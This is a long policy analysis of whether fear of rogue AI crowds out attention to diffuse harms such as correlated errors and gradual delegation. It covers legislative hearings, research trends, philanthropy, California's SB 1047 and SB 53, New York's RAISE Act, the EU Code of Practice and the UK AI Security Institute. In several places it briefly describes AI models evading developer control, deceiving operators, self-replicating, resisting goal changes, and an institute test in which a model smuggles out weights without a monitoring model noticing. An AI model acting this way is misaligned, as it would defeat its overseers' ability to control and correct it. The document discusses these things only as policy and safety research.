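Many of these speeches did not discuss harm. When speakers proposed a response to AI's effects on work, 55.2% of the proposals were to promote or invest in AI, 21.8% were to regulate or restrict it, and only 2.3% were to compensate workers. If something is drawing legislators' attention away from workplace harms, it seems more likely to be hope for economic growth than fear of rogue AI.

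*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) reports that ten of the sixteen participants in the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024 represented industry, and that the prevailing view at the hearings put AI's potential benefits above both its current harms and its risks.

Evidence from American states comes closer to a test. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared reports by AI committees in 18 states with academic writing on AI risk. None of the state reports mentioned the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, although 48% of the academic works did. If warnings about this risk crowd out slow and diffuse harms, the state reports should have had ample space to discuss them.

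Of the 18 reports, 61% mentioned discrimination. But five mentioned over-reliance on AI, three mentioned the concentration of power, only one mentioned loss of human agency, and none mentioned risks from many AI systems interacting. Here too, the reports gave more space to benefits than to risks, and company representatives made up a large share of the people the committees consulted.

Eighteen reports are a small sample, and a state committee has less reason than a national government to consider a global catastrophe. Still, officials who completely ignored rogue AI mostly overlooked the slow harms too. Removing rogue models from the Bletchley agenda would probably not have been enough to put accumulated delegation on it.

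Some of this neglect may reflect a considered judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by only 26.8% of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%. Over-reliance came eighth, and only 20th when experts in each risk rated its severity. The five-year horizon suits cyberattacks better than over-reliance, though, because a dependence that takes a decade to form may look mild after five years.

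### Research on safety has overtaken research on ethics

The balance has shifted most clearly in academic research. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. The share of accepted papers on AI safety, which here covers misuse as well as loss of control and related technical work, rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. It overtook the share on AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and unaccountable decisions. The conferences almost tripled in size over those years, so the number of safety papers grew from about 35 to about 1,300 a year.

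Safety research can overtake ethics research without taking people or money from it. Since ethics was the smaller of the two fields in 2025, at least 87% of that year's papers belonged to neither. Safety could have grown by drawing entirely from other work, such as faster image recognition. To show a diversion, researchers would have to find people or grants that moved from ethics to safety.

Silva makes a stronger case about what safety researchers leave out. Direct harms to society come up in 78% of the ethics papers but 11% of the safety papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Part of this gap comes from the method, which put each paper in a single category. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would count as ethics, however dangerous its author thought the problem was. But the gap matters if governments and companies turn mainly to safety researchers for advice, because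 few of those researchers study harm to particular groups.

The size of the shift also depends on how researchers count papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched a different set of conferences by keyword and found almost equal numbers of papers in the two fields from 2020 to 2025, with 2,874 purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. About 83% of collaborations between co-authors stayed within one field, and 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two.

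That separation fits the complaint that the two groups don't learn from each other. It is weaker evidence that one group is drawing researchers from the other, because the map combines six years of papers and so can't show whether anyone changed fields. The separation is also incomplete, since about half of authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both lists.

### Following the money

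Diverted money should be easiest to spot in private grants. The 2023 analysis of search data also listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of groups that work on present-day AI harms. In 2021, Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the warnings peaked, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the industry, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two.

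On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, though they set no timetable. The Bletchley summit opened the same day, so the debate around it may even have helped attract the money.

These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but they cover only a few recipients and stop in 2023. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, and a slow change in donors' priorities would not have appeared by then.

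Work on extreme risks has received far more money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites a 2024 news report that the Future of Life Institute had received more than $600 million to address existential risk from AI, about three times the ten philanthropies' pledge. That sum could pay for a great deal of research and lobbying. It lets one side of the dispute promote its views more widely, which is a concern for anyone who thinks money buys access to ministers.

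But a large gift for work on rogue AI does not necessarily take money from work on other harms. Evidence of diversion would be in the accounts of foundations that fund both. If a foundation stopped paying for audits of hiring software in the year it began to fund tests for deceptive models, that would be a good example of crowding out, especially if its total budget had stayed the same.

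## Which harms do the frontier-model laws cover?

Frontier-model laws mainly cover weapons, cyberattacks, a few serious crimes and models that escape control. They mostly leave out losses that build up slowly from ordinary mistakes. This pattern comes from four texts: a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, the law California enacted a year later, a New York law that takes effect in January 2027, and the EU's Code of Practice.

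Suppose identical errors by one model cost thousands of firms a total of $1 billion over two years. This would not count as a catastrophe under either American law, and almost certainly wouldn't have under the vetoed bill. The EU Code might cover it, but the model's developer would be the first to judge whether it does.

### What counts as a disaster

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024), which was vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if a human doing the same thing would have committed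 a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A final clause added "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

The damage could come from more than one event, and the clause on cyberattacks expressly mentioned a series of them. The bill applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, and to some modified versions of those models. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports that people called it everything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian" before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

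Exactly a year later, California enacted SB 53. An archive of AI legislation reproduces its text as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

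- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped the one based on training cost. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the large developers.

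New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but complained in an attached memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), which also quotes the memorandum. The original bill had covered death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.

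The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk the same way SB 53 does. It differs mainly in enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines for large developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to identify and manage "systemic risks", as defined in the AI Act, from their most capable general-purpose models. The Code's safety chapter names four risks that they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code sets no threshold in deaths or money.

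| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | EU Code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | Mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage for some harms, or comparable grave harms | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Same as SB 53 | No figure, but a "significant impact" on the EU market |
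| Must it be a single incident? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost, and of some modified versions | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53, but only for models with a link to New York | Signatories whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk under the AI Act |
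| Wording closest to loss of control | Conduct with "limited human oversight" that would be a crime | "Evading the control" of the developer or user | Same as SB 53 | Humans unable to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
| $1 billion of ordinary errors | Almost certainly outside | Outside | Outside | Possibly inside |

### A billion dollars of spoiled food

Suppose that 5,000 food wholesalers use the same ordering assistant, built on a frontier model large enough for all four texts to apply. The model misjudges demand around public holidays and orders too much fresh food. Each wholesaler throws away $200,000 of stock over two years. That is about $270 a day, small enough that a manager might blame the weather, but together they lose $1 billion. The model did its task badly, but nobody attacked it and it did not escape anyone's control.

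SB 53 requires "more than" $1 billion in damage, so the loss falls just short. The damage must also come from a "single incident", which the law does not define. A lawyer for the state could argue that the release of the faulty model was the incident and that all the waste arose from it, since the law sets no period within which the damage must occur. The developer's lawyer would argue that thousands of separate orders on hundreds of different days are not a single incident.

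An earlier version of the bill would have helped the state's lawyer because it referred to "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That version also set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. By the time the California State Assembly analysed the bill's late amendments, lawmakers had broadened the definition by lowering the threshold to 50 people, but narrowed it by removing the words about a scheme or course of conduct.

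Even if the state won the argument about the single incident, it would still lose the case, because SB 53 also requires the model to have helped with a weapon, committed one of the listed acts without oversight, or evaded control. A model that orders too much lettuce has done none of these. The wholesalers' losses would therefore fall outside the law even if lawmakers deleted "single incident" from it.

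The single-incident rule matters more for slow crimes. Suppose an unsupervised model repeatedly sends fake invoices to 5,000 firms and defrauds each of slightly more than $200,000 over two years. Theft by false pretence is on SB 53's list and the total is over $1 billion, so coverage would depend on whether thousands of frauds count as one incident. SB 1047 would have covered these frauds much more clearly, because it required only $500 million of damage, which didn't have to come from a single incident.

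SB 1047 would have done little for the wholesalers, though. Its clause on unsupervised conduct covered only acts that would be serious crimes, and an honest forecasting mistake isn't one. The final clause covered harms to "public safety and security", which spoiled vegetables don't threaten. It might have applied if the same error had emptied hospital blood banks.

The RAISE Act covers the same harms as SB 53 because it defines them the same way, but New York has an easier way to reconsider that definition. The act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that must publish a report every year from 2028, including any changes to the law it recommends. California's Department of Technology must also review SB 53 every year, but only its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Those definitions determine which companies the law applies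 to, so the required review doesn't extend to the harms it covers.

The American definitions also focus less on rogue machines than critics might expect. Only one of the three behaviours in SB 53 is loss of control. The others are helping someone who wants a weapon, and conduct that would be an attack or a crime. All three involve an identifiable bad act by a person or a model, whereas the wholesalers' losses involve none. This fits the psychological finding that people judge intended harms as worse than equal unintended ones, although the texts are not proof that this bias influenced the legislators.

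### What the EU Code requires beyond its four risks

The European Commission's Code gives the wholesalers a better chance, because companies must assess the four named risks and also list other risks that could stem from their model, analyse them, and decide which are systemic. They have to draw on the Code's examples, which include risks to economic security, non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes, and risks from the concentration of power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the four as compulsory and says companies are "also expected" to look for others.

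If the wholesalers were in Europe, their losses would fit several parts of the Code. Its examples include "economic security," and it lists unreliable performance and the number of businesses using a model as sources of risk. It also directs companies to consider how fast people are adopting AI when they identify risks. A developer would struggle to claim that widespread ordinary use was irrelevant.

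The obstacle is the AI Act's requirement that the risk be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. If an old forecasting program would have made the same mistake, the developer can argue that the risk isn't specific to its model. The wholesalers could reply that they handed over their ordering only because the new model was so capable. Both arguments are reasonable, and the Code doesn't settle which is right. The impact on the EU market must also be "significant", a term with no numerical threshold.

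The developer first decides whether a risk beyond the four counts, but it must describe to the EU's AI Office how it looked for such risks. An official could then see if it had considered unreliable performance and dismissed it. The AI Office can also send companies information that they must take into account. This is weaker than a rule that unreliable performance always counts, but it gives a regulator a basis for questioning the developer's decision.

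Reporting after the event is less promising. The Code requires companies to report "serious harm to property" within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. One report can cover several similar incidents, but only if each is serious, and $200,000 of wasted food at one wholesaler might not be. A report of a serious incident must also include any related patterns the company has noticed in how the model performs, so a report of one bankruptcy might reveal the other 4,999 losses.

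The Code treats large-scale discrimination the same way as unreliable ordering. It lists non-discrimination among its examples and discriminatory bias among the sources of risk, but discrimination is not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. A company that considered discrimination and concluded that it was not specific to frontier capabilities could end its assessment there. The Code would not apply at all to the forty lenders' cheap credit-scoring models, because they are too small.

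The rules are also stricter for the four risks, because a company must define measurable levels of each risk based on what its model can do. For other risks, it can use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. This flexibility makes sense for correlated error, which depends as much on how many firms use similar models as on what any one model can do. It also gives the company more freedom to choose a lenient standard.

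### How the drafters settled on four

The Code's list of four risks was probably in place by the third draft, in March 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety plan based mainly on that draft. The plan, *Safety and Security Framework*, lists the same risks as the final text: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that even unchanged passages might change later, because the drafters might not have reached them yet. It divided the work among four groups, three of which dealt with systemic risk: one with assessing it, one with technical safeguards, and one with governance. The code's final safety chapter names the governance group's chair as Marietje Schaake, whose Bletchley roundtable had warned about threats to democracy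 and rights. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

Not everyone who wrote the chapter was therefore worried about rogue machines. But a group other than Schaake's was responsible for assessing risks, and her participation does not show that she agreed with the choice of four.

The final text briefly explains that the drafters chose the four risks by considering the types, nature and sources of risks and taking account of "international approaches", as the AI Act required. Three of the four broadly match the behaviours in SB 53. Critics could reasonably see this as evidence that a narrow agenda spreads from one document to the next, since each new text can cite earlier ones. But the drafters in Europe and California may have reached similar conclusions from the same evidence, and the finished documents would look the same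 either way.

The strength of the evidence does not fully explain which harms are on the list. Uuk and colleagues rated loss of control only "weakly plausible" based on experiments with models available up to mid-2025, and gave none of the eight relevant properties they examined, such as strategic deception, their strongest rating. The evidence that different models share errors is firmer, yet companies must assess loss of control and are allowed to dismiss shared errors. The drafters could defend this on grounds of severity, because losing control of a powerful model might be irreversible. Uuk and colleagues add that risks with complicated causes tend to look less well supported than they are, but this argument also applies to diffuse harm.

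### Evading control and giving it away

The wording on loss of control is narrow in a different way, because it covers only a model's actions. SB 53 and the RAISE Act refer to a model "evading" control. If a council's staff leave the ranking of housing applicants to software until they forget how to do it themselves, the council has lost control of its decisions, but the software hasn't evaded control. Loss of control through gradual delegation therefore falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, however much damage it does.

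The EU wording is a little broader, because it defines loss of control as people no longer being able to direct a model, whatever the reason. But the European Commission's Code then lists possible sources of such risks, and nearly all are properties of the model, such as deception, self-replication or resistance to having its goals changed, which the housing office's software does not have.

One provision in both state laws could cover a wider range of harms. It requires frontier developers to report "loss of control" of a model that causes death or bodily injury, but the laws don't define "loss of control". If hospital staff relied on a frontier model for so long that nobody could correct it, and a patient died, a lawyer could argue that this was loss of control. A single death would be enough. But the provision only requires a report to the state, and it doesn't cover purely financial harm.

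The gap matters even inside the companies that make frontier models. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a hypothetical AI company that lets AI agents write and change its own software. They based its safeguards on the published policies of real developers, then applied methods that engineers use in aviation and nuclear power to find hazards that arise when every part works but the parts interact badly.

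They found that control could erode without any model misbehaving. Reviewers may come to trust the agents' code, and small exceptions to the rules accumulate. Each change passes its own review, but nobody checks their combined effect. In the public documents, someone had authority to expand the use of agents, but nobody had matching authority to cut it back. The documents also named nobody as responsible for the catastrophic-risk assessments and quarterly summaries, which correspond to legal duties in California.

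Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have such people without publishing their names. Their analysis covers what outsiders can verify, and other analysts might have drawn the system differently. They also note that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code defines loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight. SB 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the law defines catastrophic risk by a list of disasters, so a slow decline in the quality of review counts only if it could lead to one of them.

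### The bills in Washington

Members of Congress spent much of 2026 proposing national rules, several of which would override state laws. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. The 269-page draft would require audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that large developers would have to disclose and address "catastrophic" risks. For three years, the bill would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

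House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported. A safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By late July, the main bill on frontier models was the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), also from Obernolte and Trahan. Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that it could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing such models.

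Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a different draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The draft would also give AI companies a duty of care, which in ordinary law means an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. This duty could help the wholesalers more than a list of catastrophes would, because it normally covers careless mistakes, but only if Congress did not limit it to catastrophic harms.

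Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had meanwhile given some congressional offices its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable, imminent and large enough to kill or badly injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws.

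This draft uses the same numbers as SB 53, but the word "imminent" makes it even less suited to covering slow harm. A loss of $270 a day at each of 5,000 firms is never imminent in the ordinary sense, and by the time the total reaches $1 billion, the harm has already happened.

The fiercest criticism of Anthropic's draft bill came from people worried about dangerous models. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it even harder, legally, to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft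 Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that some ideas about slowing AI development were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz replies that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed tougher measures in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. These measures would do much more about dangerous models than the October draft, but they would do little for the wholesalers, whose problem appears only after thousands of firms have started using a model that passed its tests.

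### The case for narrow laws

Supporters of narrow laws can point out that a company needs to know whether a law applies to it. Before training begins, a developer can estimate how much computing power it will use, and officials can check its revenue. SB 53 requires California, when it reviews who the law covers, to consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify this. Hochul similarly complained that the first version of the RAISE Act lacked precision.

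A law on correlated error would be harder to write because someone would have to decide how similar two errors must be, over what period to add up the losses, and how to separate the model's mistakes from those of the firms using it. But a duty to report could be fairly simple. A large developer might have to notify the state when it learns that the same fault has affected more than 1,000 business customers, regardless of how much each lost. That number is arbitrary, as is a threshold of 50 people.

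The same idea answers part of the argument about small firms. SB 53 states an intention to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which is sensible when the alternative is to make every start-up write a plan for preventing biological attacks. A rule covering the wholesalers' case would not have to burden small companies, because the duty could fall on the one large company that made the model. The forty lenders' case is harder because their models came from small vendors, so any rule covering those models would burden smaller companies. SB 53 acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need more legislation, but it does not mention what happens when many of them make the same mistake.

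Newsom vetoed SB 1047, then signed a law with lighter duties, and the final RAISE Act lost the original bill's audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). This is decent evidence that governors are reluctant to sign demanding laws on frontier models. It does little to show that including diffuse harm would have kept them from becoming law, because SB 1047 was vetoed even though it hardly covered diffuse harm. One of Newsom's stated objections was that SB 1047 overlooked smaller models, yet the law he signed the next year kept the same computing threshold.

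American courts can also strike down a state law that burdens interstate commerce too heavily, and federal law can override it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Hochul signed the act soon after an executive order by President Trump that aimed to limit state regulation of AI. MultiState suggests that restricting the law to models developed or operated in New York may help it survive legal challenges. That is a good reason for a state to limit where its law applies, though it doesn't explain why a model operating in New York should be covered for theft but not for unreliable ordering.

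Another defence is that narrow laws can produce information for broader ones. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to start with transparency and gather the evidence that later regulation will need. But companies will provide evidence about the risks they have to report. California would learn almost nothing about wasted stock from ten years of reports on weapons and escaping models. The information may be thin even on catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

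The best argument for narrow laws is that other laws can cover other harms. Most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and the RAISE Act is unusual in targeting catastrophes, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. A law on one kind of harm doesn't weaken laws on others unless it restricts them, and SB 53 largely doesn't. Its ban on new city and county rules for frontier developers covers only catastrophic risk, so the ban would not stop a city from requiring developers to track repeated errors among local businesses.

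The June draft in Congress would have imposed duties concerning catastrophic risks, but it would have banned any state law "targeting the development of AI models". A state could probably still have regulated how a wholesaler or a bank uses AI. But a state law requiring developers to test for errors that recur across thousands of customers might well have broken the ban, although the federal bill contained no such duty. That would be crowding out in the legal sense, caused by a ban broader than the bill's duties.

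## What were the AI safety institutes told to study?

Britain's AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 with a remit that ranged from biased software to models that escape human control. In February 2025 a minister removed bias from the remit but kept loss of control. He justified the change on grounds of national security and crime, and the institute began a programme on overreliance and financial instability the same year, although removing bias does look like the crowding out that critics had predicted.

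### The remit of 2023

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces Britain's AI Safety Institute to a Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls them saying that AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them, with consequences for government, jobs and national security. His government had set up a frontier AI taskforce by the summer of 2023, and made it permanent as the institute on the last day of the Bletchley summit.

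The launch announcement, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised research on all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely, which ministers called extreme but most unlikely. The details are in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It set four priorities for early tests:

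- whether models could help people commit cybercrime, spread disinformation or obtain weapons
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, privacy harms, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy
- how easily an attacker could break a model's safeguards
- loss of control, which meant testing whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to their attempts to intervene

The department expected to study some societal impacts after a model's release, using incident reports and data on how people used it. It also suggested that the institute might learn to measure "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects of integrating AI into society". So although the summit's organisers had left most diffuse harms to other bodies, the institute they launched there was allowed to study them.

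Loss of control had a narrower meaning, because that part of the list includes only abilities of models. The institute would have studied the housing office, if at all, under societal impacts.

Ministers can write a broad remit without funding it, so hiring is better evidence of what they wanted. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that it had 23 technical researchers and that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was joining to lead its work on societal impacts. But in *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), published that May, the institute acknowledged that it had so far concentrated on how models themselves could be misused or cause inadvertent harm.

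### Twenty grants for risks outside the model

The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, proposed to correct this with up to £8.5 million in grants for "systemic AI safety", which it announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It defined the field as the study of societal risks from AI's deployment "beyond the capabilities of individual models". The *International AI Safety Report* uses the same phrase for systemic risks, perhaps because the institute housed the report's secretariat.

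The institute illustrates the difference with the example of a power station. Testing a model might show that it can help someone attack the station. Research on systemic safety would examine how vulnerable the station is and how its operators could protect it, possibly with AI.

More than 300 applicants competed for the first grants. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, outside reviewers shortlisted 82, and 20 won awards of up to £200,000. The first round could therefore cost at most £4 million, less than half the sum announced at Seoul.

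Some grant winners studied accumulated delegation or something close to it. The institute's summary includes research on how automation affects operators' skills and on the risks of using AI in local government decisions, both of which apply to the housing office. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London won a grant to help workplaces counter systemic risks. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham proposed ways to investigate systemic AI incidents and learn from them. Three projects examined how AI agents compete or cooperate, since agents might learn to collude without any designer intending it.

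Other winners worked on narrower technical problems, such as running AI models confidentially or stopping them from working out where someone took a photograph. None of the 20 titles mentions discrimination or the forty lenders' problem of many organisations depending on the same model. The institute also expected results within about 12 months, which is too short a time to observe housing staff losing their skills.

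### Bias goes, escaping models stay

The institute was renamed before it announced the winners. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that it would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He had set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office.

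Kyle also wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His department was dealing with those through other schemes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination. The Bletchley organisers had defended their agenda by citing the same division of labour.

The letter discussed loss of control last. Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report* as saying that danger may come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. He concluded that Britain must not ignore this risk.

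In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects people and society, said a whole range of harms might now go unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a downgrade of ethics.

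Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". That is consistent with excluding bias only if the institute was already doing little work on it. In that case, the renaming did less damage than Birtwistle feared, but the institute had also been doing less than its broad 2023 remit covered.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, had a different worry. She noted that the renamed institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and warned that superficial testing could let military AI pass as safe before it was ready. She also wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. She did not mention bias in her statement. All three critics objected to the government's turn towards security, or to how it might carry that out, and none of them blamed fear of rogue models.

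### Overreliance joins the programme

The renamed AI Security Institute covered more than crime and weapons. *Our Research Agenda* listed six kinds of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. The last was new for 2025 and covered risks from widespread use of frontier AI, including overreliance, changes in the labour market and instability caused by many AI agents interacting.

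The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's first four priorities: critical overreliance, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and crime, and financial instability. The team planned to map who uses frontier AI and for what, find out which groups and systems are most vulnerable, monitor how the risks change, and test possible remedies. It also offered outside researchers money through a Challenge Fund.

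Two of these priorities are very close to accumulated delegation and correlated error, but the institute described both in terms of sudden disasters. Its examples of critical overreliance are energy grids, supply chains and telecommunications, where dependence on AI could lead to accidents or widespread failures. A faulty housing list would not cause failures of that kind. In finance, the institute was concerned that interacting AI agents could set off a crash or leave markets short of cash, but forty lenders could refuse the same borrowers for years without causing either.

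The housing office might still qualify under a different part of the plan. The research agenda prioritizes the sectors that matter most in people's lives, especially where people encounter AI that they "cannot necessarily control or consent to", and applicants for public housing fit that description.

The agenda also shows that model testing was much further along than the work on societal resilience. The cyber team had built more than 80 automated tests. The autonomous systems team had built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one of them, the model has to smuggle out a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) while doing a legitimate job, without another model detecting it. The societal resilience team's plans were mostly about data it had yet to collect.

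This is partly because the team was new. But findings on related subjects suggest that testing models remained the easier habit. Researchers working on human influence surveyed more than a thousand people and found that most UK respondents wanted AI to disclose that it is not human and to refrain from expressing emotions. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute followed the survey with RealityTest, which checks in five languages whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks. This is useful information that researchers can gather in a laboratory.

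In a similar case in finance, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee drew on the institute's work in 2026 when it concluded that frontier AI had increased risks to financial stability. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade body, this work was a set of tests in which the latest models carried out multi-stage cyberattacks with little human help. So the institute informed regulators about financial stability by testing what individual models could do to a bank's computers, rather than what thousands of similar models might do to a market.

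### Who gets the money?

Ministers usually announce only total funding, so it is hard to compare spending on societal resilience with spending on alignment or model testing. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised the institute another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, but did not divide the sum between programmes. The same package included £100 million for a laboratory on AI and biological threats and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry.

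The full £8.5 million announced at Seoul is about 7% of that £120 million. The comparison is only a rough guide to priorities, because the Seoul grants were a single scheme from two years earlier and some of the new money may pay for research on overreliance.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in October 2026 that the AI Security Institute had over a hundred technical experts, and DSIT reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. These figures also don't show how many of the experts study workplaces or markets. The institute currently gives seven examples of its research areas. Three are alignment, control and autonomy, and one is societal resilience, but the list doesn't show how many staff work on each.

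The same speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), treated new social harms mainly as a job for ministers and the law. Narayan mentioned a ban on non-consensual AI-made intimate images and a planned social media ban for under-16s. He gave the institute the separate job of helping to shape technical standards. Both of the social harms he raised have visible victims and an obvious offender or company to regulate.

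### Other countries' institutes

At least ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. The first American institute began with aims as broad as Britain's. When Sunak launched the British institute, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the American one would work with it towards "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Japan's government used the same three adjectives. A body with that aim could study bioweapons or bias in mortgage lending, so the phrase is little help in predicting its work.

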